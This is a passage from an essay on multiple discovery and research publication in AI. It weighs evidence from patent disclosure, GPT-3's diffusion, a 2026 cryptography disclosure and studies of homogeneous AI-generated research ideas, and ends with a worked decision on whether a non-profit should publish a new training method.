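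The rule fails when progress also depends on something else, such as better chips. If chips improve on a fixed schedule, a field that is ahead in techniques may have to wait for them and lose some of its lead. Christiano expected this, since training researchers and building products also take time. But a lead will grow if the new technique raises the growth rate *k*, for instance by attracting additional money and people. If capability doubles every year and a technique permanently raises *k* by 1%, the field will reach a thousandfold improvement about five weeks early and a millionfold improvement about ten weeks early.

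Conjecture made this kind of argument when it said that written reasoning made models more impressive and drew investment into the field. Its case needs evidence that the growth rate rose and stayed higher, which the exponential graph doesn't provide. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, described preliminary, unpublished work comparing two simple pictures of progress. In one, an underlying trend sets the pace, so a big advance now doesn't change what to expect later. In the other, advances come at random times and each one builds on the last, so a big advance brings every later level closer. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group hadn't done rigorous statistics, but the result gives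 no support to the idea that an early technique usually speeds up the ones that follow by more than its own head start.

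## Whether publication matters if others would find the technique

A group may publish a technique years after finding it. If a group never finds a technique, everyone else waits until another group does. If the group finds it but doesn't publish it, everyone else waits for another group that both finds it and is willing to publish, which may take much longer.

The delay model has five groups, each with a discovery rate of 0.2 a year. If one has found the technique but not published it, and the other four would all publish, a public version takes 15 months on average to appear. If only two of the four would publish, it takes two and a half years, and if only one would, five years. In every case there is a 55% chance that at least one more group finds the technique within a year. So several groups can have an easily found technique while most of the field does not.

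In cryptography, researchers have twice rediscovered a technique that others had kept secret. Between 1970 and 1974, three men at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The agency didn't reveal this until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT followed with a working system very similar to one GCHQ had had since 1973. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after consulting the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. These cases are better evidence of independent discovery than most published pairs, because the first group's work wasn't available for the second to read, but we know about them only because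 the first group eventually disclosed its work.

### Earlier disclosure of patents

The best measurement of how publication affects rivals comes from the US patent office's switch to publishing applications after 18 months. The change applied to applications filed from 29 November 2000, unless the applicant opted out. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners later rejected other people's claims because an existing patent covered them or made them obvious. They compared patents filed in the month before the change with those filed in the month after. The two groups of inventions should have been similar except in how soon outsiders could read about them.

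Patents filed after the change blocked about 10–13% fewer American claims, and 5–10% fewer in European records. Two other methods gave mostly smaller effects, and the range across all methods is 2.9–14.3%, compared with the 5–15% that Clancy quotes. As a check, Lück and colleagues looked at patents whose applicants had opted for secrecy under the new law. After matching these with similar older patents, they found no significant change.

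About nine in ten of the collisions therefore happened anyway. But this figure reflects only the effect of publishing sooner, and inventors read patent applications less eagerly than machine learning researchers read preprints.

Neither research spending nor the number of patents fell after the change, so the people who would have duplicated an invention seem to have worked on something else. Lück and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this. In those studies, early disclosure led to more and earlier follow-up inventions, as close competitors moved away from the disclosed work and distant ones borrowed from it.

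Even if others would soon find a technique, publishing it can speed up later work. Suppose a rival is two months from finishing the same method when a paper appears. The method arrives only two months earlier, but the rival can spend those two months on the next problem, and everyone else can start building on the method sooner. If the rival would have kept the method secret, publication makes a much larger difference.

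### What the GPT-3 paper gave other developers

A paper can give readers proof that a technique works, instructions for using it, code, and a reason to pay attention to it. GPT-3 helps separate these because OpenAI published the results and a description of the model in May 2020 but kept the model and its training software private.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread up to 2022. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, but DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven. For most organisations the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise. DeepMind and Google already had both, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size.

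For those two, the proof mattered most. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving told him that colleagues at DeepMind had already started to scale up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of the later hype and of inside knowledge passing between companies.

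He also estimated how early GPT-3 was, by three methods. The average trend in computing power suggested that it arrived 25 months ahead of time, a trend adjusted for unusually expensive models suggested two months, and one researcher's remark suggested 12. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The three estimates disagree so much that their average isn't very informative. Still, he thought OpenAI was early mainly because it was willing to spend more than its competitors, and a convincing result can quickly bring in funding.

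The training settings and code seem to have mattered less to the strongest groups. Cottier estimated that publishing the settings saved a group copying the model about 8% of the computing cost. He thought OpenAI's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, about two months. Both groups could use Nvidia's public Megatron-LM software as a partial substitute.

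The excitement didn't depend on the paper. It surged later, when people with access to OpenAI's service began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Demonstrations don't always have this effect, though. For example, AI Dungeon players' screenshots of step-by-step reasoning didn't cause a similar surge.

Decisions about secrecy at the time often focused on the models. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studies OpenAI's "staged release" of GPT-2, in which the company gradually released more capable versions. OpenAI took this approach partly because it thought bad actors would find the trained model the hardest thing to recreate. But with GPT-3, some researchers who worried about risk thought the paper was the dangerous part, because it showed everyone what scale could do.

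Cottier's evidence supports them for the leading companies, and also suggests that delay is possible. He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for nine, and he thought both delays slowed the spread of similar models. If nobody had published the GPT-3 and scaling papers, he expected another developer to reach either result in about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. These figures are one careful person's judgement, but if they are right, publication sped up the field by months when two or three companies were close behind.

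### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

This looks like a multiple, but outsiders can't yet run the usual checks. The companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses or used similar mathematics, and without dates nobody outside can work out how far apart the discoveries were. OpenAI may also have been tipped off in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used a model to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anyone who read it knew that language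 models had become good at this kind of work. OpenAI may well have been looking already, but better models alone didn't necessarily prompt both searches.

Two companies reached results of this kind without a paper to copy, which makes it more plausible that a third company with a similarly strong model could too. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think so, since they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

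They use the argument to defend *looking* for weaknesses, however, and not to defend publishing the methods. There's no contradiction in this. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the announcement. If the average wait for another discoverer is *w* months, the chance that one succeeds in that time is

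1 − e^(−7/*w*)

If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, the chance that someone else finds the technique within seven months is 69% when the average wait is six months, 25% when it is two years and 11% when it is five years. Secrecy would therefore have a fair chance of lasting long enough even if rediscovery were certain eventually. Other organisations may take much longer than seven months to switch, which makes secrecy less likely to last long enough for them.

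Because of the announcement, people who want to break encryption now know that the underlying mathematics has weaknesses, and not to look for them in the newer standards. OpenAI had taken a similar risk with o1, when it kept the method secret but showed that it worked. Here the warning was clearly useful because people can replace vulnerable systems without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its findings didn't affect any system in use.

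A month before the cryptography announcement, secrecy had limited what outsiders could learn about AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic had shared with METR, an independent evaluator. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that an analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

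If Anthropic is right, its competitors don't already know everything it knows, and some of what it knows would save them time. That counts against the view that techniques reach every leading laboratory at once. But it's weak evidence, because a company has good commercial reasons to hide information even if there's only a small chance a rival could use it. The redactions also may not have been about techniques. METR had seen measures of training progress, computing power and forecasts for a future model, and these could help a rival decide where to spend money, as GPT-3 did.

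Because of the redactions, readers can't check METR's conclusions against the evidence behind them. Secrecy will also distort the record of multiple discovery. If two companies find a method in 2026 and a university publishes it in 2028, a historian relying on published papers will credit only the university and date the discovery to 2028.

### When AI systems propose the ideas

Tests of AI models uncovered the cryptographic weaknesses. As such models do more research, they could change how often discoveries coincide, most simply by speeding up discovery. Mowshowitz summarises METR's estimate as a rough doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If every group's discovery rate doubled, the 15-month wait in the five-group example would fall to 7.5 months.

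That calculation assumes that the groups still search separately. Suppose each of five groups has a 10% chance of thinking of any given technique of a certain kind. If they think independently, together they will find 41% of such techniques, and about a fifth of those found will have more than one discoverer. If all five take their ideas from the same model and get the same answers, they will miss 90% of the techniques, even though every technique they do find will have five discoverers.

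Real models fall between these extremes. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to its main idea, gave their titles and abstracts to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas by motive and method.

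A wish to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1–64.2% of the models' ideas. The chance that two ideas about different sets of papers both have this motive is therefore about 1.5% for humans and 22–41% for the models. Two ideas can share this motive and still be far from the same discovery, because there are many things to connect. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts.

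Using several models may not help much. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the answers converged in both, even when the task was open-ended. They attribute this partly to training with human preferences, which rewards familiar answers. They limit their argument to the natural sciences and accept that AI can work much more independently in mathematics, where a program can check a proof in seconds.

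Earlier evidence came from more general requests. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that different models' answers to open-ended questions had an average similarity of 71–82%. This score measures closeness in meaning, not the share of answers that match. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamines that work. In a small pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model suggested a research direction to each of 24 researchers and repeated some of its ideas.

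Ideas are usually judged against the existing literature, which can miss this problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand proposals may each look new by that standard and still follow a handful of templates. Researchers may then think they are searching everywhere while they keep returning to the same kinds of ideas. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), borrowing a phrase from Messeri and Crockett, calls this an "illusion of exploratory breadth".

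Some evidence supports the other side. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tested agents that carry out whole studies, and its subtitle describes them as methodologically diverse but empirically consistent. Human researchers also follow fashions, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes no consensus on how serious the loss of diversity in science is. None of these studies counted how often a finished discovery was made twice.

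AI will probably make duplicate discoveries more common but less independent for ideas that models readily propose. If two laboratories get the same idea from the same model, losing one laboratory changes little because the other still has the idea, but the duplication doesn't show what would have happened without the model. Publication should matter least for such ideas and most for those that models tend to miss.

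### A worked decision

Suppose three researchers at a small non-profit have a new way to train a model to search through arguments and abandon bad ones. It works well on one medium-sized model. They think it would help people study AI risks, but it would probably also help companies build more capable AI. Should they publish it?

It helps to separate two groups of readers. Let *T*₁ be how many months sooner publication would give the method to people who would use it to reduce risks, and let *b* be the benefit of each month. Let *T*₂ be how many months sooner the leading companies would get it, and *h* the harm of each month. Publishing does more good than harm if

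*bT*₁ > *hT*₂

If both groups would otherwise wait equally long for the technique, the waiting times cancel, and whether to publish depends only on *b* and *h*. In that case, if others would find the technique soon, the decision matters less, but the answer is the same. Early rediscovery can affect the answer only if the two groups would wait different lengths of time.

The best case for publishing is that the two waits differ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the companies already have the method and have kept quiet, and that they would otherwise need ten months. Then *T*₂ is 0.4 × 10, or four months on average. Outside researchers might wait 15 months for someone else to publish. In that case, publishing is worthwhile if a month's benefit is more than 27% of a month's harm. A paper would also let others find mistakes, which matters a lot when the method has been tested on only one model,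 because keeping it secret protects nobody if it doesn't work.

The case for withholding is strongest if the companies probably don't have the method. If there is only a 10% chance that they do, *T*₂ rises to nine months, and if outsiders would have waited ten, the benefit now has to be at least 90% of the harm to justify publishing. The companies also have the computing power to try the method on much larger models within weeks, and may lack only the evidence that it's worth trying, as DeepMind and Google did before GPT-3. Publication is also irreversible, while researchers who wait can still publish later.

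Publishing the results without the method is a poor compromise if the results are what the companies lack. Sharing the method privately with safety researchers is better, but it could still leak. If 20 people each have a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 33%.

A few facts could settle the matter:

- **Whether models suggest the method themselves.** The researchers could give the problem and the recent literature to several open models on their own computers, without hints. If one answer in 20 contains the method, many other people will see it soon. If none in 1,000 does, the researchers are probably further ahead than they think.
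- **Whether it works better on larger models.** A gain that disappears with size is useful mainly to outsiders with small models, which favours publishing. A gain that grows is a reason to wait.
- **How much it costs to try.** Outsiders can use a cheap prompt at once. If the method needs an enormous training run, only the companies can use it at first.
- **What anyone would do with the extra time.** Anthropic and OpenAI had systems to replace. If nobody is preparing for the method's arrival, a delay is worth much less.

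If the researchers decide to wait, they can post a cryptographic hash of their draft, a short string of characters that fixes its contents without revealing them. They could later prove that they had the method by that date, so they would have less reason to publish early to secure credit. If another group published first, they could also measure how long after the hash that paper appeared, which publication dates alone would not show.
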